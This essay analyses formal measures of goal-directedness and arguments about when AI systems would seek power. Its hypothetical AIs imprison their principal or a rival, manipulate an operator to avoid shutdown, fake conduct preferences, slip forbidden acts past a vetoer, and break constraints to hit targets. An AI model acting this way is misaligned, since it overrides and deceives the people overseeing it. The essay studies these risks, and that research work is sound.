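A table filled in by coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the table itself. There are 2^2046 possible tables and far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one table in a million has a description that saves more than 20 bits. *Goals and short descriptions* makes this point about tables in general. Shah's trivial utility function for this robot awards a point for each move that matches the table. Writing it down takes all 2,046 bits plus a few more for the rule about points, so it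 saves nothing. But if the table always moves the robot toward the light, "move toward the light" can replace the whole table.

A short description of behavior doesn't always describe a goal, though. "Always move left" is short, but few people would call a robot that follows it goal-directed. Even the light-seeking robot can be described just as briefly without mentioning a goal, as two light sensors wired to a motor. So simplicity is evidence of a goal only when describing the behavior by its goal is shorter than any description that leaves goals out.

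The simplicity test does better if we put the robot in a building where the light is behind ten doors that open and close at random. Simple wiring no longer gets the robot to the light. A list of routes has to cover 1,024 patterns of open and closed doors, while the goal stays the same and the robot needs only a general method for finding routes.

The reward modeling co-author who found the gap in Shah's construction argued that intelligence does favor goals, because nobody could build a machine with an effectively random policy over long histories. The table specifying it would be larger than the physical universe. For the robot with the light, a run of 300 steps needs more than 10^90 entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Shah agreed with the broader point, but noted that one could still build the randomly twitching robot, which uses a random number generator instead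 of a table.

The argument shows that real machines follow compact rules, which excludes nearly every mathematically possible policy. But "always move left" and "twitch when the number is even" are compact rules too. The co-author wanted the stronger conclusion that, given physical limits, general intelligence requires goal-directed behavior, and suggested that the disagreement might be about how much performance a system loses by departing from such behavior, which counting table entries can't settle.

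### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the comparison into a calculation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physics and predicting it as if it had beliefs and desires. Physics works better for a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A goal works better for the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, even without any search through future moves, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a direct description would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights.

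Orseau and colleagues start with even odds that a system is a *device*, meaning a rule from inputs to outputs, or an *agent*, meaning a utility function plus a tendency to take the best action for it. Agents can make mistakes, and the calculation averages over how often they do. Let M_d be the weighted average probability that the possible devices give to the observed actions, and M_g the same for the possible agents. Then Bayes' rule gives

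P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

One test of this idea uses a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. The possible devices react only to the triangle's last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10^14 rules. Each possible agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon.

| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
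|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device, although an observer might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

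The experimenters allowed only four goals, none of them a trivial utility function. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that allows every goal and every device that a computer program can express, and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. In this version, the robot with the coin-flip table takes about 2,046 bits to describe as a device and slightly more as an agent with a trivial utility function, so the trivial function gives no reason to call it an agent.

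The general version has the opposite problem with real agents, because one possible device is a program that works out the best action for a goal and then takes it. If working out the best action takes 30 bits of code, the agent description can never be more than about 30 bits shorter than the device description, however well the system plays. A programming language with this planning step built in would reduce the agent description's possible advantage to almost nothing, so the choice of language limits how agent-like anything can look.

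Orseau and colleagues considered penalizing devices for the time they take to compute. But their setup doesn't penalize agents for planning time, so nearly everything might then look like an agent, since any device can be rewritten as an agent with a trivial utility function. They suggested compensating with a larger penalty on utility functions, for example a weight of 2^−2ℓ. The penalty on the trivial function for our table would then be over 4,092 bits. We can't determine from the robot's behavior whether to double the penalty or triple it, which fits their view that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer.

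### Subtracting the length of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents for AI safety, has proposed a score instead of a probability. In the form that Xu and Rivera (2024) give in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, it is

g(π) = the highest value, over all u and M, of [min K(π′) − K(u, M)].

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, u is a utility function, and M fixes a set of beliefs about the world. The minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on u, given those beliefs. A policy scores high if it serves some simple goal so well that only a long program could match it.

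The shortest policy that does as well as the coin-flip table on its trivial utility function is the table itself, at 2,046 bits. The utility function is slightly longer, so the policy's length minus the utility function's length is at or just below zero. No other choice of u gives a difference much above zero, so the table scores about zero. The robot that moves toward the light also scores about zero, because its wiring is as short as its goal. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly with beliefs no computer could fully calculate, has an infinite score because no program can match it.

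Subtracting K(u, M) rules out trivial utility functions, but it may also exclude some real agents. A commenter on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy's overview of her research program, suspects that some very agentic programs get a low score because explicit optimization algorithms are simple. For example, an exhaustive search for the best chess move takes very few lines of code.

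An earlier version of Kosoy's measure also counts computation, so a short but slow program does not rate as simple. Trying 2^n possibilities adds about as much complexity as storing n bits. Suppose a robot opens a lock on its first try, and only one 200-bit code passes the lock's test. If there is no shortcut, any policy that matches the robot must either store the code or search for it, and either adds about 200 bits. If the goal and the test together take 60 bits, the robot scores about 140.

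### Counting the goals a policy would serve

Xu and Rivera's own measure asks how often a random goal would produce a given policy. They compare ways of drawing a policy. One picks a policy uniformly at random, and another draws a random reward function and picks a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. The score is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

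Suppose a robot moves between rooms A and B, and at each step it can stay or switch rooms. It has four policies: head for A, head for B, never move, and always move. If we pick a policy uniformly at random, each has a probability of 1/4. If we instead give each room a random reward and pick the best policy, the robot heads for the room with the higher reward. Heading for A and heading for B then each have a probability of 1/2, twice as likely as under the uniform draw, so they score 2. The other two policies score 0.

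Now suppose each of the four possible moves (staying in A, leaving A, staying in B and leaving B) has its own reward, drawn independently from the same uniform distribution.

| Policy | Rewards for rooms | Rewards for moves, very patient robot | Rewards for moves, robot that ignores the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for A | 2 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Never move | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always move | 0 | 1.17 | 1 |

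A very patient robot has three options to compare: staying in A forever, staying in B forever, and going back and forth. Going back and forth earns the average of two rewards. That average is the highest of the three payoffs with probability 7/24, as it was for Gallow's Sia, so "always move" scores 4 × 7/24, or about 1.17. A robot that ignores the future takes the action with the higher reward in each room, so every policy is equally likely to be optimal.

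"Never move" maximizes a trivial reward function that gives 1 for staying and 0 for leaving. That one function barely raises the policy's score, because the score depends on how many reward functions favor the policy. But the table also shows that the score depends on whether rewards are assigned to rooms or to moves, and on how much the robot discounts future rewards.

Xu and Rivera account for simplicity by sampling *sparse* reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places and little or nothing elsewhere. The trivial function for "never move" gives a reward in every room, so a version with large rewards would rarely be sampled.

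To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to guess which kind of draw a policy came from. If the classifier gives probability p to the random reward function, the score is p/(1 − p), so p = 0.8 gives a score of 4. They generated 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue was whether a policy stayed in one state forever. Policies the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less often and passed through states with more exits. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open.

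However, the classifiers failed to distinguish policies for sparse reward functions from policies for dense ones in these environments. In environments with less structure, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so they were hard to distinguish from random policies. The evidence so far is stronger for comparing optimal policies with random ones than for using sparsity as a measure of simplicity.

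### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a utility function predicts a system's decisions compared with random guessing. For each level of success at utility function U, they take the most random policy that achieves it. These policies range from perfect pursuit of U through random behavior to perfect avoidance. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

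MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ],

where the maximum is over those policies π_maxent. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E_π averages over what happens when the system follows π.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best prediction based on U also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going toward the cheese, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two options.

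A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They note that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

| What the mouse does | MEG if utility depends on getting cheese | MEG if utility depends on what the mouse sees and does |
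|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always runs away from it | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes toward it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row shows a trivial utility function. If utility can depend on the mouse's own actions, we can reward going left, and a mouse that ignores the cheese gets a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues say that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, provided the class of utility functions is broad enough. They avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions. So MEG relies on restricting the variables to exclude trivial utility functions, much as Wentworth's toy theorem did. It doesn't penalize complicated utility functions, though they mention such a penalty as an alternative.

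We can also miss a goal if we choose the wrong variables. A mouse that goes left to reach its nest scores 0 for seeking cheese, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal area beside a cliff. When the area was enlarged, the agent's score for the true reward function fell, because more policies now succeeded and success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the area. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best explained the behavior. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the best explanation was that it wanted only those squares, a narrower goal than the one it was trained for.

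### One behavior, several pairs of goals and abilities

All these measures assume something about how competently a system pursues its goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied what happens without such an assumption when a machine learns what people want by watching them. Because people make systematic mistakes, the machine has to work out both a person's reward function and their *planner*, the rule that turns a reward function into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation can't help.

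The robot in the building with the doors always finds its way to the light. These pairs all explain what it does:

| What the robot values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Reaching the light | Takes the best route |
| Avoiding the light | Takes the worst route |
| Making whatever move a light-seeker would make | Takes the best move right now |
| Nothing | Moves like a light-seeker regardless |

The third pair uses Shah's construction. A preference for short descriptions eliminated the trivial function for the coin-flip table, but it doesn't eliminate this one. The coin-flip function was long only because its policy was long. Here the policy has a short description, and a trivial function built from it needs only a few more words.

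Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general. Any pair that explains a policy lets us compute the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. The last two pairs consist of the policy plus a small fixed addition, so they are always close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds little length, so the second pair is about as short as the first. How close these pairs are to the shortest depends on the programming language. The result fails in some odd languages, but it holds in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

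Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for people, the correct pair is probably longer than the trivial ones, because a correct account of human planning would have to include how large each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A machine that tries to help people can therefore fail badly. If any reward function could be the true one, then whatever the machine does, there is one for which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could. Yet people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*,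 and think a machine would need some too.

Kosoy's measure includes such an assumption, since it counts a goal only if the policy performs well on it. This excludes the robot that wants to avoid the light and plans as badly as possible. Penalizing computation also counts against the third pair, because checking whether a move is the one a light-seeker would make takes as much computation as finding the route. These assumptions are reasonable for a system that engineers trained to succeed at something, but they come from knowledge of how people build such systems, not from behavior alone.

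The pairs give the same prediction of the robot's next move, but different predictions of what it would do if the developers installed a better planner. A robot that wants to reach the light would get there faster, while one that wants to avoid it would start to run away.

### Is a simple goal a dangerous one?

Fernandez expects most systems that are best modeled as maximizers to seek computing power and try to survive. If he knows a system's goal better than its habits, he predicts its behavior by imagining what he would do if he had that goal, and he would usually want more resources.

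Shah answered that this reasoning would also apply to laptops. Many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptop is pursuing some goal, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. He also pointed out that Fernandez had based the argument about risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization, which is what Shah was asking for.

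A defender of the definition replied that it is also meant to explain why a mouse acts like an agent, and that a definition implying mice are dangerous would be a bad one. On this view, a system is more dangerous when the best model of it is a more powerful optimizer. That handles both the mouse and the laptop, but it means that having a goal is only part of the case for danger.

Another commenter liked the definition but doubted that it would help anyone assess a proposed AI. To find out whether a maximizer is the best model of the AI, we would have to work out what the AI does and compare that with what various maximizers would do. By then, we could probably check directly whether the AI would deceive us.

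Even for a powerful optimizer, the length of the goal is a poor guide to whether the system will try to stay on. "Switch yourself off" is a very short goal, and a capable planner that had it would shut down immediately. A long utility function can still give a robot a reason to stay on. The warehouse robot with ten crates and random utilities almost always chose On, although nobody could shorten its list of utilities much. "Win this game" and "win as many games as possible" differ by a few words, but only the second gives a chess machine a reason to keep itself running after the game ends.

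## Does the danger require goals about outcomes rather than conduct?

Omohundro's chess machine has a reason to keep running because its goal is about how its games turn out. People also care about how they behave, and many won't lie even when a lie would get them what they want and nobody would find out. An *outcome preference* is about how the world turns out, regardless of who brings it about or how. A *conduct preference* is about how the agent itself acts, such as a preference not to lie. A utility function over whole histories can include both kinds, but one over final states leaves out conduct. So an AI with strong conduct preferences could plan well, maximize expected utility and still not seek power.

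### One person, three plans

Suppose Ana runs a large company with the help of a very capable AI, and her deputy wants her job. The AI has three possible plans for the next ten years. It can work as Ana directs. It can lock Ana up somewhere safe, run the company itself and hand it back to her in year ten. Or it can lock up the deputy. Here is how well each plan satisfies two preferences about Ana and one about conduct.

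| Plan | Ana is in charge in year ten | Ana is in charge in every year | The AI imprisons nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its work | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Locks up Ana until year ten | 95% | 0% | No |
| Locks up the deputy | 90% | 90% | No |

An AI that cares only about year ten would lock up Ana. An AI that wants her in charge throughout would never do that, but it would lock up the deputy. An AI that refuses to imprison anyone would do its work and accept a one in five chance that Ana loses the company.

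The contrast between the first two columns comes from Steve Byrnes. In 2025 he wrote that a superintelligent AI that wanted him to end up with power might do best to imprison him, gather power for itself and hand it over later. One that wanted him to keep power continuously would presumably be *corrigible* to him, meaning it would let him correct it or switch it off. He called this a toy example and didn't recommend it as a design. The deputy's fate is one reason for caution, since a condition that must hold at every moment protects only the people it mentions. It may not even protect Ana. If she decides to retire in year four, the AI has a reason to stop her.

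A commenter on Byrnes's earlier post *Consequentialism & corrigibility* raised a similar problem with off switches. Byrnes had suggested an AI that most prefers that he not press the switch, then that he press it and the AI turn off, and least prefers that he press it and the AI stay on. The commenter objected that this AI would try to manipulate him into not pressing, much as Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons predicts. On this view, people want an AI that would turn off if they tried to turn it off, which is a fact about cases that may never arise.

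### Pure and mixed consequentialism

Byrnes calls a preference *consequentialist* if it concerns only the state of the world after a course of action is over, especially long after. An agent can care about several dates, such as the years 3000 and 4000, and still be a pure consequentialist. Other preferences may depend on what happens along the way. For example, a preference that Ana be in charge in year ten is consequentialist, but a preference that she be in charge in every year isn't.

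Byrnes points out that the restaurant customer in Yudkowsky's pizza money pump wastes his money only if he cares which pizza he ends up with. He might instead enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

Byrnes mainly argues that an agent can have both kinds of preference, as people do. He sketched an AI that scores each possible plan separately on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control." It then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. He was replying to people who thought this line of research was doomed, and he left open how an AI would learn such a concept or apply it in unfamiliar situations.

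Several commenters rejected his classification. One saw "the humans remain in control" as a straightforward preference about every future time. Another predicted that the control score would have bugs, and that the AI would then turn the universe into paperclips. Both classifications lead to the same predictions, which matter more than the label. A condition that must hold at all times rules out plans that violate it now and restore it later, but it still gives an AI reasons to gather whatever helps maintain it.

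How the AI combines its preferences matters more. Suppose Ana's AI values her being in charge in year ten at 100 and counts each imprisonment as a loss of 30. Doing its work gives her an 80% chance of being in charge then, so it is worth 80. Locking up Ana is worth 95 − 30 = 65 and locking up the deputy is worth 60, so the AI does its work. Now suppose the deputy wins over the board, and the chance that Ana stays in charge without drastic measures falls to 40%. Doing its work is now worth only 40, so the AI locks up Ana, even though its preferences haven't changed. An aversion of more than 100 would have prevented this in every situation, because the outcome is never worth more than 100. A commenter asked Byrnes about this choice of weight, and suspected that a weight heavy enough to make the AI safe might also make it useless.

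### What Yudkowsky assumes

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect a superintelligence to be a pure consequentialist, at least by default. As evidence he cited the essay on coherent decisions, which discusses whether an AI will visibly act against its own preferences. An observer can't tell whether an AI is doing that without first assuming what its preferences are about.

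A commenter replied that Yudkowsky does make his assumptions clear. He states that the hospital administrator cares only about the number of lives saved, and it's obvious what the person with the pizzas is supposed to want. In discussing the Allais paradox, he even allows that someone might value the comfortable feeling of certainty while deciding, which isn't a preference about the future. He only doubts that the feeling is worth more than the millions of dollars or the lives at stake.

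Another commenter pointed to technical work on corrigibility. Yudkowsky co-wrote the main paper, which defines utility over an action, an observation and a second action, the complete history of its three-step scenario. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't read a related paper that also uses histories. He still guessed, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky would answer any direct question about a utility function's domain correctly but hadn't applied the answer to the rest of his thinking. He also added a caveat to his article saying that he might be misreading Yudkowsky, and suggested that instead of asking why Yudkowsky expects pure consequentialism, readers could ask why someone *might* expect it.

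The critics have the better case based on the texts. But if utility ranges over histories, the argument for risk needs a separate reason to think that an AI will care mostly about how its history ends. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's examples offered one such reason, that people will want advanced AI to be useful on certain tasks across a wide range of obstacles, which narrows its likely goals before anyone applies a coherence argument.

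### Would outcome preferences win out?

Byrnes considered three arguments that AIs would have goals about outcomes rather than conduct. One is about training, which is a separate subject. The other two are about competition between AIs and competition between preferences inside a single AI.

According to the external competition argument, pure consequentialists will outcompete everyone else. Byrnes accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. But he expects a single AI to gain lasting control, and thinks it could do so without being a pure consequentialist. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't one, and Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast copies of von Neumann could prevent any rival from ever arising.

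This reply isn't very reassuring, because the mixed AI in it has taken over. It also assumes a single winner. If many AIs compete for centuries, small handicaps compound. Suppose a pure AI and a mixed one start with equal resources, and the pure AI's grow by 5% a year and the mixed AI's by 4%. After 500 years the pure AI has about 120 times as much. In another discussion, a commenter argued that competition could instead favor the mixed AI, since an agent that pursues its goals by any means will struggle to find partners. That seems right as long as an AI needs partners, but it favors conduct preferences that others can see, and an AI might fake those.

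According to the internal competition argument, an AI that reflects on its own preferences will let its preferences about outcomes override the rest. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated. In his view, people who make the argument often describe "optimization pressure" as an outside force acting on the AI, when it comes from the AI pursuing what it wants by methods it wants to use. He also objects to picturing conduct preferences as rules that an AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes, since someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their full intelligence to be one.

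The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's examples replied that even an enthusiastic rule-follower looks for clever ways to satisfy all its preferences at once, and some of these will look like loopholes to the people who wrote the rule. Ana's AI might imprison nobody but persuade a doctor to keep her in a clinic for ten years. Whether that counts as imprisonment depends on how the AI understands the word, so the objection is about how well its concept matches ours.

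In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes still expects a ruthless superintelligence unless someone invents new techniques. A commenter on the post imagines AI systems left to work in a closed box until they have made as much intellectual progress as human civilization makes over centuries. What they first learned from human writing would fade, and selection by consequences would determine everything. This thought experiment suggests that an initial mixture of preferences needn't last.

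### Passing preferences on

An AI with preferences about its own conduct may not pass them on when it builds another AI. The commenter who raised the problem of loopholes compared an AI that prefers not to commit murder with one that prefers more people to be alive. The AI that wants more people alive has an obvious reason to give its successor the same preference, because the successor's actions will affect how many people are alive. The AI that prefers not to commit murder may have no such reason, since it wouldn't be the one committing its successor's murders. In the same way, someone who is disgusted by insects may be glad to let somebody else pick them up. Ana's AI could refuse to imprison anyone and still build a replacement that locks her up. An AI that wanted her in charge in every year would object to this no matter who locked her up. The same worry applies to an AI that rewrites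 itself, which is much like building a successor.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a rule-following AI. One of its articles forbids the AI to break a rule even to prevent similar or greater violations by others, because the aim is to keep its own agency untainted, not to maximize overall compliance. Such an AI wouldn't lock up the deputy even to stop him from locking up Ana. But the constitution also recognizes that an agent can be involved in a wrong by enabling it, and building a dangerous successor could count as enabling one.

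Another participant argued that the preferences people want in an AI are more like integrity and loyalty than disgust. Suppose an employer asks a person of integrity to build a successor that shares that integrity and won't disempower anyone, and to speak up if they don't intend to do the job properly. That person would either try to do it or say that they wouldn't. The participant would pass on any norm they endorsed on reflection, and saw their own future self as a kind of successor. Byrnes suggested that our ordinary notion of responsibility already covers what we build. If he built a robot to murder you, he would have been a bad friend even though he didn't kill you himself.

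The commenter accepted that these extra preferences and instructions would be enough, but doubted that anyone knows how to build them so that they last as an AI becomes more intelligent and has more options. The defender of integrity thought careful developers could test for them if the AI wasn't faking, but still saw a substantial chance of catastrophe.

The successor argument works against narrow rules about what the agent does directly. A rule against causing anyone's imprisonment, by any route, carries over to successors. Because it refers to consequences, it looks more like an outcome preference, as the commenter noted about rules with fewer loopholes. But it doesn't require the AI to prevent imprisonments by other people, so it gives no reason to lock up the deputy.

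### Can an AI obey absolute prohibitions and still plan well?

Ana's AI abandoned its aversion to imprisonment when the stakes rose. One remedy is a prohibition that no stakes can outweigh. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes an agent that ranks acts by their expected *deontic weight*, meaning how far they uphold or violate the agent's duties, and uses ordinary expected value only to break ties.

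Taken literally, this would paralyze the agent, because nearly every act has some risk of violating a duty. If Ana's AI locks the office at night, there is a tiny chance that she is still inside. Barrington's solution is to round the expected deontic weight. Suppose imprisoning one person weighs −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 4% risk of imprisoning Ana comes to −0.04, which rounds to zero, so the AI decides by ordinary value alone. A 10% risk comes to −0.1, which counts against the plan. A 1% risk of imprisoning a hundred people also counts, since it comes to −1. A rule that ignored all small probabilities would miss this last risk.

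Small risks can still accumulate. If the AI takes a 4% risk fifty times, the chance that it imprisons Ana at least once is about 87%. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its allowance of risk.

An agent like this violates the *sure-thing principle*, a relative of the independence axiom. The principle requires that if you should do something whether or not E is true, you should also do it when you don't know whether E is true. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If another chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger only frightens her. If Ronnie were sure that the first chamber was loaded, his duty would stop him from pulling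 the trigger. If he were sure that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But when he doesn't know, he treats the 1% risk of killing her as zero and pulls the trigger to prevent the many possible deaths.

No utility function over Ronnie's four possible results fits these choices. By Shah's construction, a utility function over histories does fit them, because it can treat killing Amber knowingly and killing her through a small risk as different outcomes. Barrington argues that the violation doesn't make the agent exploitable in any sense it would recognize. An agent that gives up value to keep a duty isn't worse off by its own standards, since it never judged acts by their outcomes alone.

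That defense covers the refusals but not another problem with rounded prohibitions, which can give an AI a reason to avoid information. Ronnie would rather not find out which chamber is loaded, because either answer would stop him from preventing the deaths. Similarly, if Ana's AI badly wants the office locked, it may prefer not to check whether she has gone home.

Barrington also proposes splitting the system into a *maximizer* that suggests acts and a *vetoer* that blocks those with unacceptable risks. The maximizer should learn that blocked acts are worthless, so Barrington sees no pressure on the system to drop its prohibitions. But the maximizer may also learn which forbidden acts get through. Suppose it considers 10,000 acts, half of them forbidden, and the vetoer wrongly passes one forbidden act in a thousand. Five get through, and if forbidden acts are the most effective, the maximizer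 chooses one of those five. Barrington acknowledges the problem of loopholes and gives the example of an AI that is forbidden to kill and instead makes people so miserable that they kill themselves.

Later work treats rules as compatible with planning and sometimes helpful to it. In *Bounded Morality* (2026), a plan that breaks a rule scores minus infinity, and the remaining plans are ranked by their results. This reduces the planner's work, because it can skip forbidden plans. With four actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,048,576 plans. A rule that removes one action at every step leaves 59,049, or less than 6%.

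However, some of the skipped plans may be valuable. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a rule-following agent in a simulated rescue task. Before each action, the agent checks whether another available action would lead to a state its rules prefer, such as one outside a hazard zone. If so, it takes that action instead and keeps the rest of its plan. It therefore refuses to rescue victims from hazard zones whenever its rules prefer an alternative, and its later steps may no longer make sense because it doesn't plan again. A planner that searched for the best permitted plan from the start would avoid the incoherent steps but would still refuse those rescues.

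*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests AI agents that have to meet performance targets. Some broke ethical constraints when they saw no other way to meet the target, and could identify the same actions as unethical afterward. The paper recommends training agents to treat such constraints as limits on which strategies are available, instead of as penalties to trade off against reward. In Ana's case, the penalty would be an aversion worth 30, and the limit would be a prohibition. Decision theory allows a capable planner to have such a prohibition, but it is harder to say whether training can instill one that means what its designers intended.

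### Sole, dominant or merely present

An AI can be dangerous without being a pure consequentialist. The AI that valued Ana's position at 100 and assigned a penalty of 30 to imprisonment was a mixed consequentialist, and it locked her up once her prospects got worse. But having some preferences about outcomes isn't enough to make an AI dangerous. Byrnes strongly expects any superintelligence to have some, but if a well-made prohibition always outranks those preferences, they only affect which of the permitted plans the AI chooses.

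The argument for risk requires an agent that cares more about outcomes than about its own conduct, though it can care about both. One defender of coherence arguments said that they start to break down only when an agent's preferences about its immediate actions are stronger than its preferences about the future those actions lead to. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes similarly describes the AIs he worries about as having preferences about the future "not just as a tie-breaker on the margin, but as the main event."

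An AI's outcome preferences don't have to outweigh its conduct preferences in every situation for it to be dangerous. An AI might refuse to lie, steal or break a promise, whatever the reward, and have no objection to copying itself onto other people's computers. If there are five routes to power, and an AI's conduct preferences have a 90% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others, the chance that they block all five is only 59%. So the argument for risk requires that an AI's outcome preferences outweigh whatever conduct preferences stand in the way of at least one route to power that the AI is able to take.

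## How far into the future must an AI's goals reach before power is worth seeking?

An AI can care mostly about outcomes and still have no use for power, because power takes time to acquire. If everything the AI cares about will happen in the next five minutes, a plan that starts to help next year is useless to it. So the argument for risk has to assume that AI systems' goals reach far enough ahead for gathering power to be worthwhile. How far that is depends on how quickly an AI can get power and how much it gains from having it.

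### Three lengths of time

Writers on AI use "horizon" for at least three lengths of time. *Task length* is the size of job a model can finish, usually measured by how long the job takes a skilled person. The *training horizon* is how long after an action its results can still affect the model's reward in training. The *goal horizon* is how far into the future the model's own goals extend.

The length of the tasks an AI can do and how far into the future its goals reach can differ widely. A coding system might finish projects that take a person a month and care about nothing that happens after it hands over the code. A chatbot whose conversations last five minutes might care whether its advice hurts somebody ten years later. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a dog, which comes when called to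 get a reward shortly but plausibly does nothing for a reward months away, whereas people work now to get a holiday next year.

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that a system that finishes long projects has to keep returning to the same target despite obstacles, which looks a lot like wanting it. A system that switched targets at each obstacle would rarely finish anything. This seems right, but the wanting only has to last as long as the project. A system that finishes month-long projects can be indifferent to what happens after the month ends.

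### When gathering resources pays

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step by sorting crates. It could instead spend ten steps gathering equipment, earning nothing, and then earn 3 points per step.

Suppose the robot runs forever and discounts later points by a factor of g per step. Sorting from the start is then worth 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g). Gathering first triples the points per step but delays them by ten steps, so it is worth 3g¹⁰/(1 − g). Gathering first is better when g¹⁰ is greater than 1/3, which means g above about 0.896.

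Suppose the robot doesn't discount at all, but its run ends after N steps. Sorting earns N points and gathering earns 3(N − 10), so gathering is better only if N is more than 15. In a 20-step run, gathering earns 30 points and sorting earns 20, but in a 12-step run, gathering earns 6 and sorting earns 12.

Power may also come faster, be worth more, or be harder to get. Suppose gathering takes d steps and succeeds with probability p, after which the robot earns m points per step. If the attempt fails, someone switches the robot off and it earns nothing more. Then gathering is the better choice when gᵈ > 1/(pm), or, with a fixed end, when N > d × pm/(pm − 1).

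| Steps spent gathering | Points per step afterward | Chance of success | g must exceed | Steps left must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 0.896 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 50% | 0.960 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | never pays | never pays |
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 0.803 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 0.333 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 100% | 0.712 | 10.3 |

Easier or faster access lowers both thresholds. A bigger prize does too, but no prize will make a robot with nine steps left spend ten steps gathering, because its run would end first. A robot with g = 0.5 gives a point ten steps away 1/1,024 of the weight of a point now, so it will gather if the equipment multiplies its earnings by more than 1,024. A large enough prize can therefore make a discounting agent seek power, but not an agent whose goals end before it could use that power. Neither discounting nor a fixed end does much to prevent power-seeking if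 the agent can get power in a single step.

Biologists and economists use the same kind of comparison. According to *Why wait?* (2026), someone choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later should wait if the reward grows by a larger factor than discounting shrinks it. In a worked example, a reward grows in proportion to time and the chooser discounts at a constant rate of 0.05. The reward at time 25 is five times the reward at time 5, while discounting over that interval divides its value by about 2.7, so waiting is better. The best time to collect is time 20, because after that the reward grows by less than 5% per unit of time. An agent that discounts may therefore gather resources for a while and then stop.

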